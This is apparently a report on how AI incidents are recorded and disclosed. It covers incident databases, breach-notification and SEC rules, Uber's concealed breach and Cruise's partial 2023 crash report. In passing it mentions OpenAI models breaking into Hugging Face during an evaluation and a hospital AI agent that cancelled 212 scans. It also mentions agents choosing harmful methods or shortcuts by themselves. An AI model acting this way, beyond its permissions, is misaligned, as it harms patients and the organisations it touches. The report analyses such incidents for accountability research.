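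The AI Incident Database's title is the most careful of the five, but it also frames the incident. Its "during cybersecurity evaluation" closely follows OpenAI's "during model evaluation", and the summary begins with what OpenAI reported. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to base a new record on a primary document where possible, such as a court filing, a regulator's notice or a company disclosure, but warn that such documents can be worded to deflect responsibility. When the company has most of the evidence, its own account may be the best primary document available. The editors also list OpenAI as developer, deployer and harmed party. The last label is defensible, since it only means the company suffered an adverse consequence, but a search for organisations harmed by AI will return OpenAI alongside the company its models broke into.

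### What counts as a labour problem

Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, tested both collections by asking what AI had done to workers. A search of the OECD's monitor for American events affecting workers between January 2023 and August 2024 returned 600 incidents with 6,744 news reports. The monitor's software had marked 35% of the incidents as future threats, compared with 25% of all incidents in the monitor. The figure was 70% in arts, entertainment and recreation. Ledford suspected that the news overrepresented this sector, and pointed to heavy coverage of the Hollywood strikes.

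The AI Incident Database had no filter for workers, so Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents it then held and searched their 3,545 reports for terms such as "hiring", "firing" and "workplace". The terms matched reports in 126 incidents. After reading them, Ledford kept 57 in which AI had affected people's work. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were relevant, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" were.

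The totals of 600 and 57 are not directly comparable, because the searches covered different periods and used different tests. Ledford's test was much stricter, and the OECD's label also included people who build AI systems. But someone could quote either total as the number of incidents in which AI affected workers.

Ledford's main warning is that the records depend on how reporters framed each event. After Amazon's experimental hiring tool discriminated against women, some reporters blamed sexist training data, while others wrongly presented the tool's output as better than human judgement. Reporters whose articles appeared in the same record often disagreed about whether the event was a labour matter, and a single article that treated it as one could justify including it. Ledford concluded that neither collection could support a comprehensive policy on AI and work.

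### Who answers for the harm

News reports are better evidence of how people reacted to an AI incident than of what went wrong inside the system. Richards and colleagues coded all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports for who was harmed and whether the developer and deployer were known. To study reactions, they then read 638 reports on the 48 incidents for which editors had tagged at least one "response".

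The editors introduced a tag in 2023 for official acknowledgements by the companies responsible. They applied it to 163 reports, but only five fitted the definition. These included Microsoft's post about Tay, a chatbot that produced racist messages within a day of its release, and a security company's report on a robot that collided with a toddler. The companies promised to learn from these events but did not explain what they had learned.

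Other tagged reports contained statements that companies had made to journalists or regulators, often blaming somebody else. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of running articles by fake authors, said its supplier had assured it that people wrote them. The developer of a sepsis prediction tool that made far more errors than advertised noted that hospitals could adjust it.

Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. Incidents in which one organisation had both developed and deployed the system made up 45% of the database but 33% of those with responses. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with responses. An unknown developer can't issue a statement, so the responses to these incidents came from victims, schools, police and legislators. Four-fifths of the incidents with no known developer or deployer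 involved deepfakes.

In one deepfake case, students at a New Jersey high school circulated AI-generated nude images of female classmates. Parents organised, a 14-year-old student and her mother lobbied in Washington, state lawmakers promised legislation, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill. Across the deepfake cases, Richards and colleagues found that legislators focused almost entirely on punishing the perpetrator and paid little attention to the social media companies that let people post such images anonymously. Framing the incidents as misuse had apparently shaped the remedy even when nobody could identify the person to blame.

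The response also seemed to depend on who was harmed. Microsoft responded with a blog post when Tay harmed its users, but it opened an investigation within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation. Reporters also varied in whom they blamed. People usually blame the human driver when an automated car crashes, but some journalists blamed Tesla when its cars hit parked emergency vehicles.

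These patterns are suggestive at best, because the 29% represents about 14 incidents, the comparison of Microsoft's responses has one case on each side, and editors' use of the tag had drifted from its original meaning. The tiny number of official responses also does not measure how often companies disclose incidents, because the database would not include an incident that a company kept quiet.

### How a label moves the totals

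Hoffmann coded harms as intentional or unintentional in work published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. AI failures contributed to 89 of 200 incidents randomly sampled from the AI Incident Database.

In 48 other cases, 24% of the sample, Hoffmann could not tell whether a user had misused an ordinary model or a developer had built one to do harm. Both are intentional, so the choice doesn't affect the number of intentional harms. But it does affect whether the developers were also to blame or had users who defied their intentions.

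A label can also move a case between the intentional and unintentional totals. Hoffmann's misuse category requires a user who means to cause harm. The manager whose AI agent cancelled 212 scans broke the terms of use but meant no harm, so the case would probably count as an AI failure and a failure of human oversight, both of which are classed as unintentional. If the developer's statement called it "misuse", newspapers repeated the word and a coder accepted it, the case would be counted as intentional. Ten such changes in a sample of 200 would raise the intentional share by five percentage points.

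Negligent harms can be counted as unintentional, because Hoffmann presumes that borderline cases were unintended. When Starbucks introduced a scheduling algorithm that gave its staff unpredictable shifts and incomes, Hoffmann judged it unlikely that the company wanted to cause them hardship and classed the case as unintentional. A union might reasonably call it reckless. The AI Incident Database accepts negligent harms, but the guide's three labels for them (misuse, failure and security) overlap.

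Adding more coders would not remove this dependence on the news. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* describes a project in which language models reclassify the AI Incident Database's reports under five schemes, and a pilot comparing eight models with expert reviewers. Even perfect agreement would show only that models and experts read the same reports in the same way. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, describes a more promising method. Under one of the database's classification schemes, coders mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential" and keep the passage that led them to it. Readers can then see whether a cause is based on an investigator's finding or a reporter's guess.

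### The word companies avoid

Companies could fill many of these gaps. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalled founding the AI Incident Database in the hope that companies would contribute their own records, but said this had not happened as hoped.

McGregor again blames liability. A catalogue of incidents is a record of harm, and people who sue can obtain it through legal discovery, in which each side gets the other's documents. Companies therefore collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws. They can record what a customer believes or what needs repair without conceding that the product hurt anyone. The fault frame can thus be part of a company's records long before anyone drafts a press release.

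The legal risk is growing. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were awaiting the outcome. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This might well make products safer, but outsiders would still depend on the news as much as before.

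McGregor also expects governments to collect security incidents more easily than product harms, because security data has long been shared and is less threatening to powerful companies. OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "security incident", which fits this distinction but is weak evidence of a legal strategy, since the event was a breach of security. McGregor's account as a whole draws on years of conversations with companies and governments, not on a study of their files.

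### What the totals can support

The biggest problem with the totals is the selection effect, a distortion that arises because some kinds of event are likelier to enter the record than others. Suppose that in one year there are 1,000 harmful faults and 50 events in which an AI agent chooses a harmful method by itself. If the press covers 2% of the faults and 60% of the agent stories, a database built from news will contain 20 faults and 30 agent stories. The agent stories will look more common although faults were 20 times as frequent. If editors tire of the subject and cover only 30% of the agent stories the next year, the total will fall to 15 with no change in the technology. (All these figures are invented.)

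The direction of the distortion is partly known. Atherton and McGregor expect spectacular events, prominent companies, wealthy countries and English-language stories to be overrepresented, and harms inside private organisations to be underrepresented. Hoffmann thinks that coverage favours misuse over less visible harms from working systems used in unsuitable settings. AI failures still outnumbered misuse in Hoffmann's sample, and the extra attention misuse receives makes that result more convincing.

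Incident databases also give one record each to events of very different scale. One record covers the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and the government resigned. Another covers a robot's collision with one toddler. Paeth and colleagues add that journalists sometimes merge several events into one larger story, which leaves database editors without the details needed to separate them.

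So neither collection can show that AI is becoming more dangerous, or that one company is more careless than another. Calculating a rate would require a denominator, such as the number of times people used each system, and the number of records can rise because editors do more work or add old events late. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* takes a more defensible approach by dividing the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracking each theme's share of coverage.

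The collections are better for showing that a kind of harm has happened and for finding cases to study more closely. They can also provide minimum counts. Hoffmann found at least 11 incidents in which faulty facial recognition led to a wrongful arrest, and a legislator could safely quote that figure as "at least 11".

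## Data breaches: what two decades of disclosure rules did

Until 2003, an American company that lost its customers' personal data could usually decide whether to tell them, much as an AI developer can often decide today whether to reveal a near miss. That year, California began requiring companies that held its residents' data to tell those residents about breaches. Other states copied the law, and federal disclosure rules for investors and critical infrastructure came later. Researchers have since measured some of the effects, and courts have ruled on companies that tried to avoid the duty to disclose by describing breaches as something else.

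### Customers, investors and the government

California's breach notification law took effect on 1 July 2003. It covers anyone doing business in the state who holds computerised personal information, which originally meant a name together with a Social Security number, a driving licence number, or a financial account number and the code needed to use it. A company must tell the people affected if an unauthorised person has acquired their unencrypted information, or if it reasonably believes this has happened. The law originally set no fixed deadline, requiring notice without unreasonable delay. Since January 2026, companies have had 30 calendar days from discovering the breach.

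Whether a company must disclose a breach depends on what happened to the data, not on whose fault it was. It has to write to its customers whether a foreign intelligence service broke in or a thief took an employee's laptop from a car. It has to send the letter however it chooses to frame the breach.

The law's effect became obvious in early 2005, after fraudsters posing as legitimate businesses had bought personal records from ChoicePoint, a data broker. ChoicePoint first wrote to about 35,000 Californians, because only California required it to tell anyone. Officials in other states then asked about their own residents, and the company notified roughly 110,000 more people. By 2018 all 50 states had breach laws. Since 2012, California has also required companies to send its attorney general a sample of any breach notice that goes to more than 500 residents, and the attorney general publishes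 these samples. The list doesn't depend on which breaches reporters choose to cover, which is a large advantage over the AI incident databases.

In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, added a rule requiring listed companies to tell investors about material cybersecurity incidents. Companies report these incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form they use to announce important events. According to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*, a company must file within four business days of determining that an incident is material, and it must not unreasonably delay that determination. The filing must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or reasonably likely impact on the company. The US attorney general can postpone a filing that would endanger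 national security or public safety.

Whether a company must disclose a breach depends largely on whether the breach is "material". *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) quotes the Supreme Court's test, under which a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it had significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. When an outcome is uncertain, courts weigh both its probability and its magnitude. A breach that creates a 10% chance of losing a customer worth 30% of revenue might deserve about as much weight as the certain loss of a customer worth 3%, though judges don't apply a formula.

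Materiality covers more than financial harm. Debevoise's *Lessons learned* (2025), a law firm's review of the rule's first year, describes a statement in which SEC staff told companies to consider harm to their reputation, customer relationships and competitiveness, and the possibility of lawsuits or investigations. Framing can therefore affect whether an incident meets the legal test, because damage to a company's reputation depends partly on how the press explains the incident. The same event could be material under a negligence frame and immaterial under a fault frame, which gives a company that expects gentle coverage a slightly better argument for not filing.

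The third rule, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, sends reports to the government. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) describes it as a move from voluntary to mandatory reporting after attacks such as the SolarWinds hack and the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack, which shut down a major American fuel pipeline. Inside Privacy's *CISA delays cyber incident reporting rule for critical infrastructure* notes that it applies to certain organisations in 16 sectors. They will report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the statute bars people who sue a company from using its report as evidence. That protection addresses the fear of legal discovery that McGregor blamed for companies' reluctance to catalogue AI incidents, but it also keeps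 the reports from the public.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's breach law | An unauthorised person acquires unencrypted personal information, or the company reasonably believes so | 30 calendar days from discovery | The people affected; also the attorney general if there are more than 500 | In force since 2003 |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | The company determines that a cyber incident is material | Four business days from that decision | Investors, through a public filing | In force; banking groups want it rescinded |
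| CIRCIA | The company reasonably believes that a qualifying incident has occurred, or it pays a ransom | 72 hours for an incident; 24 hours for a ransom | CISA | Final rule awaiting approval |

More than four years after Congress decided that incident reports should be compulsory, CIRCIA's reporting duties still don't bind anyone. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for the final rule and sent it to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The rule was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, and the government relies on volunteers for most reports. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, published by the law firm Wiley, says that the final draft is not public. It lists disputes over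 which organisations and incidents the rule should cover, how fast they should report and how far the rule duplicates other reporting laws.

The SEC's rule is still in force, but five banking and securities associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to rescind Item 1.05 (DLA Piper, *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules*, 2025). They repeated the request in April 2026 in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). As a fallback, they asked for much narrower requirements and explicit legal protection for forward-looking statements (freewritings.law). ICBA (2026), the community bankers' association and one of the signatories, argued that the rules single out cybersecurity above every other risk and make companies publish details that attackers could use as a "roadmap."

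The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, is sympathetic to shorter disclosures in general. Debevoise (2026) quotes a January statement in which he warned that an "avalanche" of immaterial information can hide what investors need. The SEC then scheduled a proposal to "rationalize disclosure practices" for October, according to Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026). The disclosure changes it proposed on 13 November dealt with executive pay, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), and did not change Item 1.05.

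### What the rules changed

States adopted breach laws in different years, which gave researchers something close to a natural experiment. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2002 to 2009 to compare changes in states that had adopted a law with changes in states that had not yet done so. They controlled for lasting differences between states and for national trends. On average, the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1%.

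The estimate could be too low. Someone who receives a breach letter may check their bank statements, find a theft they would have missed and complain about it, which makes the law look less effective. National companies also sometimes wrote to everyone affected, as ChoicePoint eventually did, so people in states without a law got some of the benefit. The study also can't show how the laws worked. Customers may have protected their accounts after getting a letter, or companies may have improved their security to avoid sending one. The effect on companies matters more for AI, because members of the public can often do little after hearing that a model misbehaved.

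*Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) examined companies' incentives by comparing cyberattacks that companies had disclosed with attacks that they had withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 0.7% in the month of discovery for the disclosed attacks and by about 3.6% for the withheld ones.

Some of the difference is probably due to the cover-up itself, but Amir and colleagues concluded that managers had tended to withhold the more severe attacks, which would have hurt the share price more in any case. The study also can't include the attacks that stayed secret, which matter a great deal to a manager deciding whether to keep quiet.

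The figures can replace the invented ones in the earlier disclosure model. If *D*, the cost of disclosing, is 0.7 and *E*, the cost of exposure, is 3.6, a company should disclose when the chance of exposure is above 19%. If admitting a severe attack would have cost 1.4, the threshold rises to 39%. Amir and colleagues used a different model, based on what investors already suspected, and estimated that managers disclosed once investors saw a 40% likelihood of an attack. The similarity between 39% and 40% is a coincidence, because the first is the chance of exposure and the second is the likelihood investors assign to an attack. Both models imply that a company will usually say nothing about an attack that nobody suspects, unless a law requires it to disclose.

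Item 1.05 was supposed to be that law, but so far it has produced few reports. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found far fewer filings in the first year than expected given the rise in ransomware. Companies reported quickly but gave minimal detail.

The wording of the form also affected which item companies filed under. According to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC cybersecurity disclosure trends*, some companies at first used Item 1.05 even for incidents they did not consider material, possibly because they feared that the SEC would second-guess them. In May 2024 SEC staff asked companies to keep Item 1.05 for material incidents and suggested Item 8.01, a voluntary category for other events, for the rest. Greenberg Traurig counted 41 companies that had disclosed a new incident since April 2024, 26 under Item 8.01 and 15 under Item 1.05. A later count by Debevoise, reported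 in compliancehub.wiki's *SEC cybersecurity 8-K disclosure two year tracker 2026*, found 50 companies using the voluntary item and 29 the mandatory one between December 2023 and May 2026, or about one company a month making a mandatory filing across the US stock market.

Companies may now be using Item 8.01 because they want to tell investors more than they have to, or because it lets them disclose an incident without conceding that it is material. Most of the incidents first reported there were never later found to be material. The counts don't show which motive is more common, and they leave out every incident that a company judged immaterial and didn't file.

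### Uber's bug bounty

In November 2016, two hackers told Uber that they had downloaded its data and wanted money. They had records on 57 million riders and drivers, including about 600,000 driving licence numbers, which state breach laws protect. The FTC was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber, and the company's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, had testified in that investigation ten days before.

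Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find and report security flaws. The payment was about ten times the programme's usual maximum. The hackers signed nondisclosure agreements that falsely stated they had not taken or stored any data. Uber told neither its customers nor the FTC. Its new management disclosed the breach a year later, and the company then paid $148 million to settle with the states.

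Calling the payment a bug bounty would have made the hackers researchers and left no breach to report. The label was plausible because Uber had a bug-bounty programme and the hackers had found a real flaw, but they had also copied the data and demanded payment. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. He received three years' probation. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025, rejecting an argument that the agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact.

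The defence had argued that Uber's lawyers were responsible for deciding whether to disclose. Whatever the merits of that argument, any reporting rule faces a practical difficulty, because security staff learn what happened, lawyers decide what to call it, and each group can honestly believe that the other is responsible for telling the regulator.

### Four accounts of the SolarWinds hack

Uber said nothing about its breach for a year, but the next dispute was about companies that did tell investors something. In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to network-management software made by SolarWinds. Thousands of organisations installed the updates, and the hackers then broke into some of them. In October 2024 the SEC charged four technology companies with misleading investors about how the hack had affected the companies.

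The SEC found that Unisys had described cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions in which hackers had taken gigabytes of data, and that Check Point had described the risk only in generic terms. Avaya had told investors that the hackers reached a limited number of its emails, but not that they also reached at least 145 files in its cloud storage. Mimecast had failed to disclose what kind of code the hackers stole and how many encrypted credentials they accessed. Unisys paid $4 million and the others about $1 million each, without admitting or denying the findings. The charges relied on older rules about misleading statements because the companies had made the statements before Item 1.05 existed.

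The cases differ in strength. Unisys's wording was misleading, even though each sentence might be legally defensible on its own, because an investor who reads that hackers might break in will reasonably assume that the company doesn't know they already have. Mimecast had disclosed a good deal, and its case was about how much detail is enough. Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented from all four cases. They considered the missing details immaterial and argued that the SEC should treat hacked companies as victims of a crime. In crisis research terms, the majority framed the cases as a preventable failure to inform investors, while the dissenters framed them as a victim crisis.

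The threat of enforcement has since weakened. In November 2025 the SEC dropped a separate case against SolarWinds and its security chief. Even the largest of the four penalties, against Unisys, was only about 0.2% of the company's annual revenue, so such fines probably would not persuade a company to disclose something it badly wanted to hide.

### How reporting a flaw became respectable

Companies are much more open about security flaws than about breaches. A flaw that nobody has exploited resembles a near miss, and software companies now disclose thousands of these flaws a year, often thanking the people who found them.

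In the 1990s, many companies ignored people who reported software flaws or threatened to sue them. Some researchers responded by publishing the full details immediately, which forced companies to act but also helped criminals find targets. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure grew out of this conflict. The finder reports the flaw privately to the company, or to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The company then has a fixed period to prepare a repair, after which the finder, the company or both publish the details. The finder can publish even if the company has done nothing. CERT's standard period is 45 days, and Google's Project Zero normally allows 90.

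Much of the pressure on companies to release repairs comes from the deadline. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosing a vulnerability made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. In the earlier model, a credible outside finder raises *p*, the chance of exposure, to almost 100%, so staying silent is pointless and the company's best option is to publish first with a repair ready.

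The system also reduced *D*. Since 1999 a common catalogue has given publicly known flaws neutral identifying numbers, so a new entry looks like routine maintenance. Bug bounties made finding flaws a paid job. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law. So many companies now publish their flaws that customers distrust one that never does. The fault frame became normal here because someone outside the company could usually check the fault and test the repair.

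AI developers have borrowed parts of this system, and it suits flaws that outsiders can find by using a public model. It works less well when a developer's own staff see a model misbehave before release, because there is no outside finder to set a deadline. Models are also harder to repair than ordinary software, where a company can often correct the faulty lines of code. A developer that trains a model not to take one harmful shortcut may not know whether it will take another. Companies can also use a legitimate channel for reporting flaws to hide a breach, as Uber did.

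### Breaches without burglars

A typical data breach has an outside attacker, a countable loss and victims the company can identify. The company can present itself as the attacker's victim, regulators can use the count to judge how serious the breach is, and the company knows whom to notify. An AI incident may have none of these features. No attacker was behind the hospital agent that cancelled 212 scans. The cancellations are easy to count, but the harm isn't, because most of the patients may have been fine. The two who received late diagnoses might never learn that software was involved.

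The three breach rules probably would not cover the case. Nobody acquired the patients' data, so California's law would not apply. The SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident requires an "unauthorized occurrence" that jeopardises a company's systems or data. Accidents can qualify, but the hospital's lawyers would surely point out that the agent's account had permission to cancel bookings. Even if they lost that argument, two late diagnoses would probably not be material to investors in a large hospital group. Under CIRCIA, there would be similar questions about whether the incident was substantial.

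The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fits the breach model much better, since it had an intruder and an identifiable victim. So breach rules are likely to catch the AI incidents that look most like hacking and miss those in which a system does its permitted job badly. Policymakers who relied on these rules alone would get a distorted view of AI risk, as they do from databases that depend on news reports.

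Breach laws also avoid the question of cause, which an AI law can't always do. People may dispute whether an AI system caused a patient's delay, and the company with the logs has an interest in the answer. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published by CSET, the Georgetown research group behind Hoffmann's study, recommends an independent agency to investigate the root causes of significant incidents, as transport safety boards do. It also recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports, because voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. An investigator with access to the logs would also reduce the company's control over the first explanation, provided that it reported while people were still paying attention.

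### Telling investors about AI

A less ambitious plan is to extend the disclosure rules that already protect investors. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new Item on Form 8-K for material AI incidents, modelled on Item 1.05. Companies would report incidents that affect the business, such as a model mispricing loans, an AI error that has to be corrected for many customers, or the sudden loss of an outside model on which a product depends. A change to a model would count only if it had such an effect. Listed companies would also describe every year how they manage AI and who is responsible for it. The SEC would publish guidance on what is material and prosecute false claims.

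Their case for the plan rests partly on what companies file now. They collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings about AI from 1,741 companies, made between November 2022 and September 2025. Most were about commercial agreements and financial results, and few mentioned safety. A language model classified 4,952 of the filings as positive, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral. The largest technology companies made few of the filings, with 14 from Amazon, 12 from Meta, 11 from Nvidia and 10 from Microsoft.

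These numbers show that investors learn little about AI failures from Form 8-K, but not that companies are hiding material ones. The form is for announcing events, and most events in a booming industry are deals, so one would expect an optimistic tone even from an honest company. The stronger evidence of a disclosure gap is that companies filed most of their reports about AI's effects under the voluntary Item 8.01, which Strauss and colleagues interpret as a sign of confusion about where such news belongs.

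One advantage of the plan is that investors, courts and company lawyers already understand materiality. A trigger based on effects should also be harder to escape by renaming the cause. A bank whose model misprices thousands of loans would have to file whether it blamed a bug, a supplier or a careless employee. Strauss and colleagues also argue that the cyber rule "seems to have worked", making disclosures more timely and easier to compare. Bloomberg Law found that the first filings were fast but nearly empty, which supports only the claim about timeliness. Strauss and colleagues credit strong enforcement for much of the improvement, but the SEC has since dropped its best-known cyber case.

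The banking groups' complaints about Item 1.05 would also apply to an AI item. An AI item would single out one more risk for special treatment, and a detailed report of how a model failed could help someone make it fail again. The second complaint is reasonable when the company has not yet fixed the flaw, but it supports delaying some details, as coordinated disclosure does, more than it supports silence. The political trend is also against the proposal. Strauss and colleagues cite Atkins's support for materiality, but Atkins has used the same principle to argue for cutting disclosure.

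A larger problem is that OpenAI and Anthropic, as private companies, were outside the SEC's reporting system when Strauss and colleagues wrote, as they acknowledge. They blame the 2012 JOBS Act, which raised the threshold for mandatory registration from 500 shareholders to 2,000. An investment vehicle that pools money from 300 people can count as a single shareholder. They propose counting the people behind such vehicles and capping the money a company can raise privately, but Congress would have to approve at least part of this. In the meantime, some information might come out through listed companies, because some, such as Microsoft and Amazon, hold large stakes in these developers and many others build products on their models.

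Even a listed developer would report only what mattered to its shareholders. A chatbot could contribute to several deaths without much effect on the finances of a company earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year, although lawsuits and bad publicity might eventually make the deaths material. A minor outage on a busy shopping day could be material immediately. Near misses would be the least likely to be reported, since an event that harmed nobody and never reached the news has usually cost investors nothing. For this reason, state laws on frontier developers base their reporting thresholds on danger to the public, and a securities rule could supplement those laws but not replace them.

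## Cruise, 2023: a robotaxi crash told by half

The United States already requires companies to report one kind of AI incident, based on danger to the public rather than cost to investors. Since 2021, companies that make or run automated vehicles have had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. On 3 October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), filed such a report on time. Cruise's report described how a human driver had hit a pedestrian the night before and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, but omitted that the Cruise car had then dragged her about 20 feet.

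Unlike Uber, which concealed its breach for a year, Cruise began contacting officials about three hours after the crash. Most of the public evidence about what Cruise told them comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and GM hired to investigate. Cruise released the report in January 2024, along with a technical study by the engineering consultancy Exponent (Cruise, 2024).

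### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a woman was crossing against the signal at 5th and Market Streets in San Francisco. A Nissan hit her at roughly 22 mph without braking, and its driver fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, where a driverless Cruise car hit her about three seconds later. It braked to a stop with her underneath. Less than a tenth of a second later, it moved off again and dragged her, reaching 7.7 mph before its final stop.

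Exponent traced this second movement to the car's collision software, which wrongly registered a hit from the side. Cruise had programmed its cars to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision but to pull over after a side one. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was meant to stop, but a map error kept the software from recognising this. The car stopped because its wheels were turning at different rates. It had still not detected that a person was underneath, and its programming allowed it to travel up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop.

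Exponent thought a human driver in the Cruise car's position probably could not have avoided hitting the woman, but an attentive one would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on. The police considered the Nissan's driver most at fault for the collision, but Cruise's software caused what happened in the last seven seconds.

### What each audience heard

The first headlines were unfair to Cruise. The fire department's statement mentioned only a woman pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle, and early articles blamed the Cruise car without mentioning the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video that proved the articles wrong, and its executives spent the night trying to correct the story. In crisis research terms, they were claiming a victim crisis. Staff also gave reporters a statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian."

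The people who drafted that line did not yet know about the dragging. At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director described it in the company's crisis channel, and more than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting that discussed it. A 45-second video showing the whole event reached the channel at 6:28. Senior leaders then considered correcting the public statement but decided not to. One employee described them as "leaning towards not sharing unless we're backed into a corner." Staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line that afternoon, and Cruise did not drop it until 13 October.

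The line was almost true, since the car did stop for a fraction of a second, but any reader would assume it had stayed stopped.

Cruise told regulators more than it told the press, though not much more on the first day.

| Audience | What Cruise said or showed on 3 October | How the audience learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Press | A hit-and-run driver was to blame and the Cruise car stopped at once; a video that ended before the dragging | *Forbes* reported it on 6 October, quoting a local politician |
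| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | An email and a briefing that did not mention it; Cruise says it played the full video, and the DMV says it did not | From another government agency |
| NHTSA | A briefing in which the video failed before the dragging; a written report that omitted it | Cruise sent the full video that afternoon |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses ride services | A phone call that did not mention it | Cruise's first full account came on 19 October |
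| San Francisco police, fire and transport officials | The full video, several times | They saw the car move again and asked about it |

Cruise's staff had decided to let the video "speak for itself" and then answer questions. This worked with the city officials. Before the NHTSA briefing, a senior lawyer called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly", and the team prepared an answer about it. But the presenter's internet connection kept failing, so nobody at NHTSA saw the dragging or asked about it, and nobody from Cruise brought it up.

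Technical language further obscured the dragging. Two employees recalled the presenter telling the DMV that the car had gone into a "minimal risk condition", the regulatory term for a safe, controlled stop, although notes from the meeting don't mention it. Cruise used the same term in its written answer to the CPUC on 19 October, explaining that the car had tried to reach this condition by pulling out of its lane. This description of what the software was trying to do was accurate but left out that a woman was under the car, which was visible in the video Cruise sent with the answer.

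The two sides still disagree about the phone call. In a sworn statement to the CPUC (2023), the analyst who took the call said Cruise's employee told her the car had stopped immediately. She also said he did not offer her any video. The employee says he did, and some of Cruise's internal messages support his account.

### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, and concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to government. Its best argument is that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within hours and played it to city officials the same day. A company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would be unlikely to show it to other agencies that might tell the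 DMV, as one of them did.

Some employees defended the company more strongly. The senior director of federal affairs stood by the NHTSA briefing and argued that the regulator could have asked questions then or after receiving the video. Others thought the written report only had to notify NHTSA that a crash had happened. Quinn Emanuel rejected that reading because the form asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

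Cruise's other disclosures make a company-wide plan unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against the possibility that people in a particular meeting noticed the gap and kept quiet. One interviewee recalled hearing that someone who had been in the DMV meeting said "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask." This is second-hand, and the person could have felt relieved without having planned anything. But Quinn Emanuel did not interview any regulators, and a forensic check could not determine which video the DMV saw. SFist (2024) reported that state regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation, so the fullest public account is one that Cruise paid for.

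Prosecutors took a harsher view. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. This is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding but does not directly contradict it. The charge concerned the written report, intent to influence is broader than intent to deceive, and companies sometimes make admissions to avoid a trial.

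The written report is also the hardest part of Cruise's conduct to explain innocently. The paralegal who drafted it said he did not know about the dragging, but the two lawyers he sent it to for approval already knew that the car had moved again. The revisions included changing "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her, and nobody discussed adding the dragging. In the ten-day follow-up, Cruise repeated the account and said there were no updates.

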